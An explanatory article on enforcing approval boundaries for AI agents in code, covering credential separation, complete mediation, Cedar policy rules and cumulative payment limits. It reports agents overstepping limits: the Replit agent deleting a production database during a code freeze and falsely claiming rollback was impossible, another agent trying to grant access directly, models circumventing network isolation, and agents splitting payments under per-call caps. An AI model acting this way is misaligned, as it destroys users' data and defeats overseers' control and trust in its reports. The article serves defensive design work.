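# Approval boundaries enforced in code for AI agents: policy engines, approval queues, confirmation transactions, signed commands, two-person approval and staged promotion gates

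## What an approval boundary is and why an instruction is not one

An approval boundary is a point in an AI system's code that an action cannot pass without a required decision, usually a person's. Companies now let AI systems send email, change databases, deploy software and start payments, and they want someone to approve some of these actions beforehand. They can write "ask before you pay anyone" into the text that the AI system receives, but that instruction is not an approval boundary. To create one, they must build the system so that no payment can leave without an approval, whatever text the AI system has received or produced.

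Engineers now use "agent" to mean a language model that works in a loop. Some of the text the model produces is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Many tool calls only read something, but others have a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent email or a deleted record. To cause a side effect in somebody else's system, a program normally needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof that the caller may act. The bank or the database checks the credential but has no access to the conversation in which a user told the agent to wait.

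Approval mechanisms therefore tend to separate asking from doing. The agent writes a proposal, a structured description of the action it requests, which changes nothing by itself. A separate program, the executor, holds the credential and carries out approved proposals. As long as the agent has no credential of its own, a proposal that nobody approves remains a piece of data. (Security engineers have an older name, the reference monitor, for a checkpoint that every access has to pass.)

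These designs often use a digest, which is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common digest function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always produces the same digest, changing one digit of an account number in the file produces a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to construct two files with the same digest. An approval that contains a proposal's digest therefore applies only to that proposal.

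To make public-key signatures, a signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. A program computes each signature from the private key and the data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the private key and that the data has not changed since, but the public key doesn't help them produce new signatures. A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key, but not that its owner read the proposal.

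### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit runs a browser-based service in which people build software by describing it to an agent, a practice known as "vibe coding". In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent more than 100 hours working on an application there and posted about it daily. On the ninth day the agent deleted his production database, which held the live data. SaaStr's account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

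Lemkin's freeze consisted of sentences in a chat. *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (Tom's Hardware) quotes one of them, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to production systems, but Replit had no switch for this. According to SaaStr, Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

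SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions the eleven warnings alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so they may have been about something other than the freeze. Either way, repeating the instruction did not stop the agent. On 20 July, two days after his first posts about the deletion, Lemkin wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such tools, and added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds later.

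According to SaaStr, the agent could reach live data because the service used a single database for development and for customers, which Lemkin had not expected. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands. When Lemkin asked why, the model produced text about having "panicked". That is weak evidence about the cause, since a model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text.

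The model's output also included a claim that rollback was impossible because the agent had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin believed this at first, but on 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reverts database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out. Neon, which supplied the databases behind Replit apps, typically keeps up to seven days of their history for this purpose. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

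Masad's post of 20 July, which NDTV reproduces, confirms that an agent working in development deleted production data. He called this "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem. The details of the freeze and the warnings come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots of the agent's output. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a similar case from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the database and backups of the startup PocketOS with one call. The agent's token had broad permissions, and the interface it used required no confirmation.

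### Why the warnings could not hold

A model computes each tool call from all the text in its input, including any instructions. An instruction makes some calls less likely, but the model can still produce them, and the instruction does not change which calls the database will accept.

Making a violation less likely is a poor guarantee when an agent makes many calls. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent disregards a rule once in every 10,000 calls to which the rule applies, and that the calls are independent. Over 10,000 such calls, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent. One violation in 10,000 calls is an excellent rate for a rule about the tone of an email, but too high for a rule against deleting the customer database, because a single violation causes the whole loss.

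Better models should violate instructions less often, and instructions are still worth giving because they take almost no effort to write and cover wishes that no one could write as a check in code, such as "don't pester the customer". But instructions aren't enough for a company that has to know in advance that no payment will leave without approval. The company can only estimate the violation rate from the agent's past behaviour, and an attacker can change how the agent behaves by planting text in a document.

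### What would have stopped each step

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, pairs each of four failures in the Replit case with a missing mechanism. Some of these mechanisms would have helped more than others.

The freeze existed only as words, and the slides replace it with a policy check, a program that rejects the request. If Replit had stored the freeze as a setting and a program had checked that setting before every database command, the destructive command would have failed no matter how the model treated Lemkin's warnings. This works only if the agent has no other route to the database.

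The second gap was the live credential, which UT Austin describes as reaching both development and production. It recommends credentials whose reach depends on how serious the effect is. But if SaaStr is right that there was only one database, a narrower credential would have helped little until someone separated development from production, because an agent allowed to rebuild tables during development could also have rebuilt the live ones.

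Nobody saw the exact change before it ran, either. The slides reconstruct the deletion as a migration (a script that changes a database's structure and sometimes its contents) that the agent sent straight to production. They propose preparing the change beforehand and binding a person's approval to its digest. Whether this would have helped Lemkin depends on what the approval request showed him. He was building without a developer and might not have understood a page of database commands, but a line such as "this deletes 1,206 executive records" would probably have been enough to warn him.

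Finally, the agent's own account was the only record of what had happened. UT Austin proposes a receipt that records each effect so that someone can check it against the actual state of the system. A receipt would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have dealt with the false claim about rollback, because in this design, before an action starts, the record already contains the way to undo it.

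Of the four, separating databases and credentials protects the most and relies least on anyone's attention, and Replit began its repairs there. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can no longer modify the production database. Its sessions connect to the development database, and it reads live data through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version, the service flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves.

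That is an approval boundary, but it has limits. The agent still writes structural changes in development, and these reach production once the user approves them. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when prompted, the service drops the data. The guarantee also covers only the database that Replit manages. If an app uses an outside database through a connection the user has added, the protection depends on what that connection permits. Masad had also announced a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

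### Three layers of restriction

UT Austin distinguishes three layers of control over an agent, though people often refer to them together as its "permissions". Each layer lacks information that another has.

Harness permissions are rules, typically in a settings file, that allow a tool call, deny it or make the session pause and ask the user. They apply only to calls that pass through the harness. If an agent writes a program that later runs on a schedule and contacts an outside service directly, that contact is not a tool call, so no rule applies and no prompt appears. UT Austin's example is a grading pipeline that sends marks to Canvas, a course-management system. A scheduled job also has no user present to answer a prompt. Even in a live session, a rule that permits "run this script" may match the script's name, not what the script does.

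Operating-system isolation restricts what code can do while it runs. Linux namespaces limit which files, processes and networks a program can see, control groups cap its use of memory and processor time, and system-call filters block selected requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. These limits apply no matter which program makes the attempt, even one the harness has never registered. The kernel can block a connection to a bank, but if it allows the connection, it cannot distinguish a transfer to the right account from one to the wrong account, because it does not interpret the meaning of the data.

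Authorization inside the application can use that meaning. The payment program has access to the supplier, the amount and the invoice, so its developers can make it require approval for a specific payment and check, just before release, that nothing has changed. But developers have to write these checks, and the checks only cover actions that go through the application. If the agent can read a file containing the database password, it can connect to the database directly and the checks never run. The lower layers therefore have to block every other route, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. The application also cannot detect whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the screen.

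### Five tiers of effects

Requiring approval for every action would halt an agent's work, so designers have to decide where to put the boundary. UT Austin sorts effects by their consequences and by how easily someone can undo them.

| Tier | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | read a code repository, inspect logs | automatic, with narrow credentials |
| Local reversible | edit a separate working copy, run tests | automatic, with a list of changes and a clean-up |
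| Shared reversible | open a draft change for colleagues, store a file in a staging area | notify people, under a stable identity |
| External consequential | send an email, publish a grade, deploy software | a person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | delete data, replace a root key | two people approve, or an emergency procedure applies |

This is a teaching scheme, not an industry standard, but its main principle is sound. The boundary should depend on an action's impact rather than how hard it is to carry out, because even a one-line command can delete a table.

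An action's tier depends on the system around it. Reading is harmless only if the agent cannot send what it has read to outsiders. The same deletion can fall into different tiers at different companies. Lemkin got his data back because a usable history existed, but PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so one call removed both. A designer who assigns a tier to "delete" has to know where the backups are and whether anyone has ever restored from them.

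### Two illustrative actions

Two invented actions will serve as illustrations from here on.

In the first, an agent in a company's accounts department reads a supplier's invoice and requests a payment of 48,000 euros. The payment belongs to the external consequential tier, but it can move into the irreversible tier, for instance if the account number on the invoice is a fraudster's and the money has moved on before anyone notices. UT Austin lists four questions for any such request: whether the fields are complete and readable, whether the supplier and the invoice exist, whether this agent may request a payment of this kind, and whether a person has accepted exactly this payment. A request with a real supplier, a real invoice and a false account number could pass the first three checks.

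The other action is migrating a production database. A software team's agent has written a script that copies customer addresses from an old column into a new table and then deletes the column. The script works on the development copy, which holds a few hundred made-up customers, and running it there is a local, reversible action. In production, the copying step may skip addresses in some formats, and deleting the column would then destroy them. Replit's documentation lists removing columns that still contain data among the changes that need care. The same script therefore belongs in the second tier when run in development and the fifth when run in production.

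The payment has a few fields that a manager can compare with an invoice. The migration is a program whose effect depends on the data present when it runs, so a reviewer can read every line and still not know how many addresses will be lost.

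## Keeping credentials and network routes out of the model's reach

An approval step is a boundary only if the agent cannot carry out the action without it. In the payment example, the company might have a clear approval screen and a manager who reads every request carefully. But if the agent's machine also holds the key to the bank's payment interface, the agent can send the 48,000 euros without creating a request.

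### What "cannot bypass" means

Security engineers developed a strict version of this idea in the 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. His panel assumed that one of the users was hostile and could write and run programs on the machine. It recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

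The assumption of a hostile user fits agents even when nobody believes the model is malicious. An agent can write and run programs, and anyone whose document ends up in its input can influence which programs those are.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the check can also disable it. The system must also invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can establish that it works in all cases. Anderson added that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. His example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check stopped whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system was therefore part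 of the mechanism, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to verify.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation among its design principles, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. This covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so a script that resends payments after a bank outage needs the same check as the original payment. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request, and it should not rely on an earlier check if someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

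The claim that an agent cannot bypass an approval boundary is therefore about the system around the model, so engineers can examine it without predicting what the model will do.

### The executor as a confused deputy

Moving the credential from the agent to an executor also moves some of the risk to the executor. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a compiler destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file.

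Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to indicate which it was using for each file. He recommended capabilities, unforgeable tokens that identify an object and carry permission to use it. The user must then give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file has no token for it.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for software that runs agents, lists the confused deputy as a threat to such systems, meaning a model that uses a legitimate capability for a person or purpose that nobody intended. An executor can have the same weakness. If the agent sends an approval number and an account number, and the executor confirms only that the approval exists before paying that account, the bank will accept the payment even if it isn't the approved account, because the executor is entitled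 to make payments. To prevent this, the executor has to take the account and the amount from the approved record and use only the approval number from the agent's message. The record then works much like Hardy's token, since it both identifies the payment and authorizes it.

### Building the arrangement

The accounts agent has its own identity, which lets it read invoices and send proposals to a single address, the proposal endpoint. It has no function for making payments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) recommends a finite list of action types with typed parameters. A proposal can then contain a supplier, an invoice and an amount, but not a free-form command that a later program might run.

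The executor runs under a different identity, preferably on a different machine, and only that identity can fetch the bank credential. The company must not leave copies of that credential in configuration files, logs or backups that the agent can read.

The bank, or whatever system receives the call, must accept payments from the executor's identity and refuse them from the agent's. Vivek Vuppala, who has built AI products for businesses, describes a case that shows the need for this in *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, published by Biometric Update. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, instead of filing a request as it was supposed to, the agent tried the endpoint that changes permissions, though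 nobody had told it to and there was no attacker. This is a single anecdote, with no count of how often the agent did this, but it shows that an ordinary remark about a deadline can be enough to make an agent try to bypass approval.

In Vuppala's recommended design, the application recognizes the caller as the assistant and refuses the change, even if the employee has signed in properly and confirmed her request. A separate provisioning service holds the credential for changing permissions. It reads the approved account, dashboard and access level from the workflow record, then checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. The design fails if the agent uses a shared administrator account, because the application then can't tell the agent from an administrator. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard for issuing access tokens, avoids this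 problem by letting an agent act for a user under its own name, with both identities on record.

The company also has to close the agent's other network routes. The safe way is to block all connections by default and have an administrator permit the few destinations the agent needs, such as the model service, the invoice archive and the proposal endpoint. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle fail-safe defaults. If the administrator forgets a destination, the agent stops working and somebody complains. If the administrator instead lists forbidden addresses, a forgotten entry leaves a route open and perhaps nobody notices. Even a short list of permitted destinations needs care, because a permitted service may forward requests, which lets the agent reach whatever that service can reach.

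In 2026, network isolation failed at AI laboratories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test environments that had internet access although the staff believed they had none. Anthropic concluded that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

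Finally, the agent must not be able to write to the rules, the proposal queue or the approval records. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with a user called O'Hara and a file called X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever access the file, you have to check both his present permissions and whether he can change the file's permissions, or change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, an agent that cannot approve payments but can add an account to the group of approvers may still be able to get payments approved through that account.

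Anderson's study includes a table of who may do what to which object. For the payment, such a table might look like this:

| Identity | Create a proposal | Record an approval | Start the payment | Change rules and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent | yes | no | no | no |
| Manager | no | yes | no | no |
| Executor | no | no | only with a valid approval | no |
| Administrator | no | no | no | yes |

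Administrators can get more access than their row shows, because anyone who can change permissions can grant themselves any other permission. The arrangement therefore protects the company from the agent but not from administrators.

Code deployment has to be behind the approval boundary, as the migration is. The production database can allow only the executor's account to change its structure, which stops the agent from deleting the address column directly. But the company's application has its own database account, which can normally change and delete customer rows. If the agent can deploy new application code to production, it can erase the addresses without a migration.

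### Where to put the check

Developers can place the check in the harness, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, at the edge of the machine, or in the system that receives the call. The check covers only calls that pass through that place. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that evaluates each request outside the agent's code before the request reaches a tool. This works however the developers have written the agent, but requests sent over a direct connection from the agent's machine to the tool bypass the gateway. A company that uses such a gateway still has to configure its network so that the agent can reach the tools only through the gateway.

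*Kairos* (2026) instead places the monitor on the host computer, where all input and output passes, so that it also covers agents whose code nobody has modified. This closes many more routes than a check in the harness, but a monitor at this level often cannot determine for certain where data came from or what the user wanted. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only permit or refuse will therefore either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. For the payment, it makes sense to combine the two approaches, so that the host blocks every connection except the one to the proposal endpoint and the payment application decides whether to allow the payment.

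Designers also have to decide what to tell the agent after a refusal. *Kairos* requires the monitor to inform the agent, because otherwise the agent may carry on as if the payment had gone out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives machine-checked definitions of security against instructions hidden in an agent's input, assumes instead that a refusal has no effect the model can observe. It uses a different definition of the attacker where refusals are visible. The concern is that a series of visible refusals gradually reveals what the check permits. For payments and migrations, informing the agent seems better, because a boundary is weak if it depends on the agent not knowing the rules, and an agent that wrongly treats a payment as complete can cause further problems.

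The main drawback of this arrangement is the engineering time it takes. Programmers have to write and maintain an executor for each kind of effect, and they have to add each new kind of action to the list before the agent can use it. The automatic part of the check should add little delay. Bhattarai and Vu set a target of less than 50 milliseconds for a typical authorization decision, though this figure is not a measurement.

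### A theorem and its assumptions

Bhattarai and Vu also state a theorem about such arrangements. Their "finite action calculus" consists of a finite set A of action types, a type system T for the parameters, a set P of policy conditions and an authorization function σ. The function takes an action, its parameters and the context, which includes the caller's identity and the scope of the session, and returns either allow or deny. The model proposes an action, a policy checker evaluates σ, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed action into a real call. In substance, the theorem is this:

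If the policy function σ is deterministic, is not a language model, and every action must pass through it, then no series of model outputs can make the system execute an action that is outside the set A or that σ denies for the given parameters and context.

Complete mediation means that every action the system executes has passed through the gate. The gate lets through only actions that are in A and for which σ returns allow, so the system never executes an action that is outside A or that σ denies.

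The conclusion nearly restates the assumptions, and it depends almost entirely on complete mediation. If some actions can avoid the gate, the first step of the argument fails, however good σ is. With complete mediation, an action that σ refused would not run even if σ were a language model. The requirements that σ be deterministic and not a language model matter because they keep its answers stable, so an attacker cannot turn a refusal into a permission by rewording the request or sending it again. Bhattarai and Vu treat complete mediation as part of implementing σ correctly, but it depends on every other credential, tool and connection in the company, so a programmer cannot achieve it just by writing σ well.

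*CONTINUITY* (2026) implements a system that issues signed permits for protected effects, and its protected tools act only on a valid permit. As a control, the experiment opens a direct path around that requirement. The effect then occurs even though every permit and receipt on the normal path is still correct. The experiment used no language model and fed the attacks in directly, so it provides evidence about the design's logic but not about how often real agents find such paths.

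An open side route can also make a properly approved action unsafe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that an agent acting outside the gate can make the world unsafe while an authorized tool is running. In the migration, the executor might confirm that the script has copied every address and then delete the old column. If the agent has its own connection to the database, it could invalidate that check by changing the new table between the two steps. The paper concludes that mediation is complete only if isolation leaves the agent no other way to act.

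Text can influence σ's decisions by changing the facts σ receives. Bhattarai and Vu argue that persuasive text cannot influence σ because it is deterministic and runs outside the model, which is true of the function itself. But if σ allows payments only when a field marks the invoice as matched to a delivery, and the agent fills in that field, the agent controls the decision. The executor or another trusted program has to obtain such facts from their source.

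Anderson's demand for a small mechanism applies here too. Bhattarai and Vu want to limit the trusted part to a parser, a policy engine, a component that labels data and checks where it may go, the tool adapters and an append-only log. *Agenra* (2026) goes further and writes its core in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program. The core checks each call against the state of the task and uses up the approval before the tool runs, and responses from tools cannot rewrite its rules. Much still has to be trusted without proof, including the Python code that carries calls to the core, the behaviour of outside tools, and the people who approve. *Agenra* can verify that an approval exists and is unused, but not that the reviewer was right.

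The theorem has the same limit because it concerns authorization, which Bhattarai and Vu distinguish from overall safety. A user who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful. If a manager approves the payment to a fraudster's account, the money is lost even though every assumption of the theorem holds.

### How a second route appears

When an agent has a way around its approvals, it is usually because somebody added a tool or permission for an unrelated reason, without realizing that it has the same effect as one that requires approval.

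A general-purpose tool is the most likely way around the check. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that a harness can satisfy complete mediation by checking every call and every fetch before executing it, but that its assumptions fail if the agent also runs an unmediated browser. In the payment example, a browser signed in to the bank can do whatever the session's owner can do. Specialized tools can overlap as well. Changing a supplier's stored account number has nearly the same result as redirecting the next payment, although no tool description would list it under payments. *CONTINUITY* therefore recommends that designers start with the effects they want to protect and route every equivalent interface through the check.

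Inherited credentials are harder to notice because nobody decided to grant them. A program usually starts with the access of whoever launched it, so an agent that a developer runs on a laptop may have the developer's cloud login, saved passwords and database connections. A credential can also allow more than its purpose requires, as did the token an agent used to delete PocketOS's data and backups. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which gives every program only the privileges its job needs, limits the damage in both cases.

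Delegation recreates Hardy's confused deputy problem between agents. If the accounts agent may not make payments but can send requests to a treasury agent that may, the treasury agent is the deputy. A rule forbidding the accounts agent to delegate would be hard to enforce because almost any message can be a request. It is more reliable to put payments behind the approval boundary for every agent and to attach the original requester's identity to the request as it passes between agents.

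Coding agents pose a particular risk if they can edit the gate itself, because their job is to change files, and the approval rules and the executor's source code are often in the same repository. If changes to those files take effect automatically, the agent can change a rule to allow an action and then take that action. The rules and the executor need a separate repository, or changes to them should at least require approval from someone whose permissions the agent cannot change.

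### Listing the identities and testing for refusal

Complete mediation is a claim about everything in a company's systems, so a team can only support it by inspecting them. The method comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara, and the team should start from the effect rather than the agent's list of tools.

1. Write the effect down in terms of its result, for example "money leaves the company's account" or "customer addresses disappear from production".
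2. Get from the receiving system the full list of users, keys and connected applications that can cause it. The project's own documents contain only the access that someone intended to grant.
3. For each identity on the list, record which people, programs and machines can use it, and where copies of its credential are.
4. Record who can grant or change that access, and who can change *their* permissions, until only people whom the company has decided to trust are left.
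5. Wherever the agent appears at any of these levels, remove the access or put it behind the boundary.

For the payment, the second step might identify the executor, two managers who can sign in to the bank's website, an old key from a previous accounting package, and a payroll service. If the old key is in a folder that the agent can search for invoices, the agent could use it to make the payment without going through the approval screen.

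The team then attempts the action with the agent's identity, from the agent's environment, and expects a refusal. An engineer should send the call directly rather than ask the model to do it, because the model might decline and the test would appear to pass even though the bank would have accepted the payment. In case the boundary doesn't work, the action should be harmless, such as a one-cent payment between two of the company's own accounts or the deletion of an empty table created in production for the test. The team should repeat the test for everything else the agent must not be able to do, such as opening a connection to the bank, writing an approval record or editing a rule.

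A refusal can also have an unrelated cause, such as a misspelled field. Vuppala's version of the test controls for this by running the same access request three ways, each time after the same successful sign-in. The first run follows the approval path and confirms that the employee can open the dashboard. In the second, the agent tries to grant the access directly, and the application should refuse and leave her permissions unchanged. The third simulates a lost reply followed by a retry, and should leave exactly one request in the system. It is important to check the permissions themselves, because an error message doesn't prove that they stayed the same.

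Anderson doubted that trying to break into a system could prove it secure. Air Force contractors and others had used "tiger teams" for this, and every team he knew of had succeeded in breaking in. Even if a team failed, he argued, the only justified conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown, because the result depended so much on the team's skill. Likewise, a refused request shows only that one route was closed on the day of the test. The test covers only the identities on its list, which goes out of date whenever somebody creates a key, installs a connector or changes a role, so the team has to update the list and rerun the test after each such change.

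## Policy engines that decide on every call

Even when only the executor can pay suppliers, the company has to decide which payments the executor may make on its own, which need a person's approval and which it must refuse. A policy engine is a program that applies written rules to each call and returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval".

### One call from request to answer

Designers usually split the work between two components. The enforcement point sits in the path of the call and holds it back until there is a decision. The decision point works out the decision but cannot execute anything. For the supplier payment, a call goes through them like this:

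1. The agent proposes paying 48,000 euros to supplier S-1042.
2. The enforcement point, in front of the executor, turns the proposal into four inputs. The principal is whoever is asking (the accounts agent), the action is paying a supplier, and the resource is the company's euro account. The context contains the other relevant facts, such as the supplier, the amount and the date when the supplier's bank details last changed.
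3. The decision point applies the rules to these inputs and returns its answer.
4. On "allow", the executor pays. On "deny", it does nothing and the agent receives a reason. On "require approval", the proposal waits for a person.

*Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, describes a proof of concept for this kind of engine. In one example, a user asks a finance agent to create a purchase order for 70,000. The user's credentials would allow the call, but the amount exceeds a threshold, so the decision point returns "require approval". The design has a fourth answer, "mask", which lets the call run with some of the data hidden. It checks rules in a fixed order. The rules that separate customers and keep data in the right region come first, and the approval threshold comes near the end, so nobody can use an approval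 to get around a rule that forbids the action outright.

The post offers no measurements. In the arrangement it recommends, the agent's workflow calls the decision point and branches on the answer, so the builders have to ensure that every tool call is checked. For that reason, ashwinijwaghmare7 warns them not to leave another workflow that reaches the same tool without that step.

A rule can rely on some of the engine's inputs more than others. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that allows bulk discounts for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a token that the model cannot alter, but the model writes the number of items into the tool call. A rule can restrict that number, but it can't confirm that the customer asked for it. This matters less for the payment amount, because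 the executor pays exactly the amount that the engine checked. The date of the last change to the bank details has to come from the supplier database, not from the agent.

### Default deny and overriding prohibitions

AgentCore Policy, Amazon's policy layer for agents, uses Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids some set of requests. If P is the set of permit rules and F the set of forbid rules, Cedar decides on a request q as follows:

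allow q if and only if at least one rule in P matches q and no rule in F matches q.

An empty rule set therefore denies every request, which is what "default deny" means. The order of the rules makes no difference, because the decision depends only on whether matching permits and forbids exist. Adding a permit never blocks a request that was previously allowed, nor does adding a forbid allow one that was previously denied.

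A prohibition should override a permission because several people write rules for the same system. Suppose the security team forbids payments to suppliers whose bank details have just changed. If the most recent rule or the one highest in the list took precedence, a colleague who later added a broad permit for the accounts agent could cancel the prohibition without noticing. In Cedar, the prohibition stays in force until somebody edits or removes it, and any exception must go in the forbid rule itself.

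This arrangement makes it easy to block too much. In one of AWS's examples, a permit lets Gold customers get refunds below 100 dollars, but a forbid blocks refunds below 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers, so the permit has no effect.

### A rule set for the supplier payment

Cedar itself returns only allow or deny. One way to get the third answer is to define two actions, paying immediately and asking for approval, and have the enforcement point try them in that order. The following rules are an illustration in Cedar's syntax:

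```
// Pay without asking: listed supplier, up to 2,000 euros
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
  action == Action::"PayNow",
  resource
) when {
  ["S-1042", "S-2210"].contains(context.supplier) &&
  context.amountEur <= 2000
};

// Ask a person: listed supplier, up to 100,000 euros
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
  action == Action::"AskForApproval",
  resource
) when {
  ["S-1042", "S-2210"].contains(context.supplier) &&
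  context.amountEur <= 100000
};

// Neither, if the bank details changed in the last 14 days
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.daysSinceBankChange < 14 };
```

| Proposal | Pay now | Ask for approval | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 euros to S-1042 | permitted | permitted | allow |
| 48,000 euros to S-1042 | no matching permit | permitted | require approval |
| 48,000 euros to an unlisted supplier | no matching permit | no matching permit | deny |
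| 900 euros to S-1042, bank details changed 3 days ago | forbidden | forbidden | deny |

The rules don't mention an account number. The executor takes it from the supplier's record, so a false number on the invoice has no effect unless somebody copies it into the record. That is why the prohibition applies to payments made soon after the record changes. It also delays payments to suppliers who really have changed banks, and the company has to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

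The migration needs only one permit rule, which lets the team's agent ask for approval. No rule permits the agent to change the production database on its own, so the policy engine denies that by default.

### Split payments and cumulative limits

The 2,000-euro limit applies to each call, so an agent can pay the 48,000 euros in 24 payments of 2,000. Each payment satisfies the first rule, so no manager gets a request. Even without an attacker, an agent that receives "amount too high" as the reason for a refusal might try a smaller amount.

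In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) acknowledges a weakness in the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking agents' tool calls. The specification evaluates each call independently, so a series of small transfers can add up to more than anyone would have permitted at once. Bank investigators call this structuring. The paper's sample passport lists a daily cap of 25,000 dollars and a limit of 5,000 per transaction, but its decision procedure keeps no record of earlier payments. Uchibeke says a draft of the next version adds running totals.

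A cumulative limit closes the gap. Let C be the sum of all payments already charged in the period, x the new amount and L the limit. The engine allows the payment only if C + x ≤ L. If L is 5,000 euros per supplier over any 30 days, the agent can make two payments of 2,000, but a third would bring the total to 6,000 and therefore needs approval.

The check and the update of C have to be a single step. Suppose C is 3,000 and two calls for 2,000 arrive at the same moment. If both checks read C before either payment updates it, both compute a total of 5,000 and pass, and the supplier receives 7,000.

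The company also has to choose which payments to add together. If it only sets a limit per supplier, an agent that can pay ten suppliers can spend 50,000 euros, so the company needs an overall limit as well. The period also matters, because a limit per calendar day lets the agent spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after.

Cedar leaves out loops and stateful operations so that evaluation finishes quickly and other programs can analyse the rules. The executor would therefore have to supply the running total in the context and make sure two calls don't use the same figure. AWS now also supports Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can refer to earlier events. A rule can require an approval before a transfer, block an action after a set number of uses, or keep a running total under a budget. But these conditions cover only one session's history. If the 5,000-euro limit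 started again with every session, an agent could pay the whole 48,000 euros in ten sessions, so the total for payments should be kept in a record that persists across sessions.

### Check, then commit

*Agenra* shows in more detail how an engine can count the uses of a permission. Its monitor checks two lists of permissions, one for what the user has granted and one for the most the application allows. It tentatively reserves a use from each list. If either list has no matching permission with uses left, the monitor cancels any reservation and denies the call. Otherwise it checks its other rules, such as those on where confidential data may go. It can also return "pause" if a rule would allow the call but some requirement is still outstanding. The tool doesn't run in that case either, and an explicit denial takes precedence over a pause. The monitor makes the reservations permanent only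 if the result is "allow", and it does so before the tool starts.

Agenra uses up the permission before the call runs, which matters when something goes wrong halfway. Suppose the bank accepts the payment but its reply gets lost. An engine that used up the permission only after a successful reply would let the agent try again, and the supplier would get the money twice. In Agenra, the monitor refuses the second attempt because the first has used up the permission. The drawback is that an attempt that really failed also uses up the permission, and the agent can't retry until somebody grants another.

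Agenra's quotas limit the number of uses, not the total amount spent. A company can still limit the total indirectly, because a permission can also restrict the range of an argument. For example, a quota of three payments, each restricted to at most 2,000 euros, limits the total to 6,000 euros.

Counting how often each permission is used makes rules harder to change safely, because widening a permission can block a legitimate task and allow an unwanted action. In Agenra's example, a task has two single-use permissions, listed in order: the first to delete item B and the second to delete item A. The agent can delete A and then B. Suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover A as well. The monitor always uses up the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses the widened one and leaves none for B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, but it can delete A twice.

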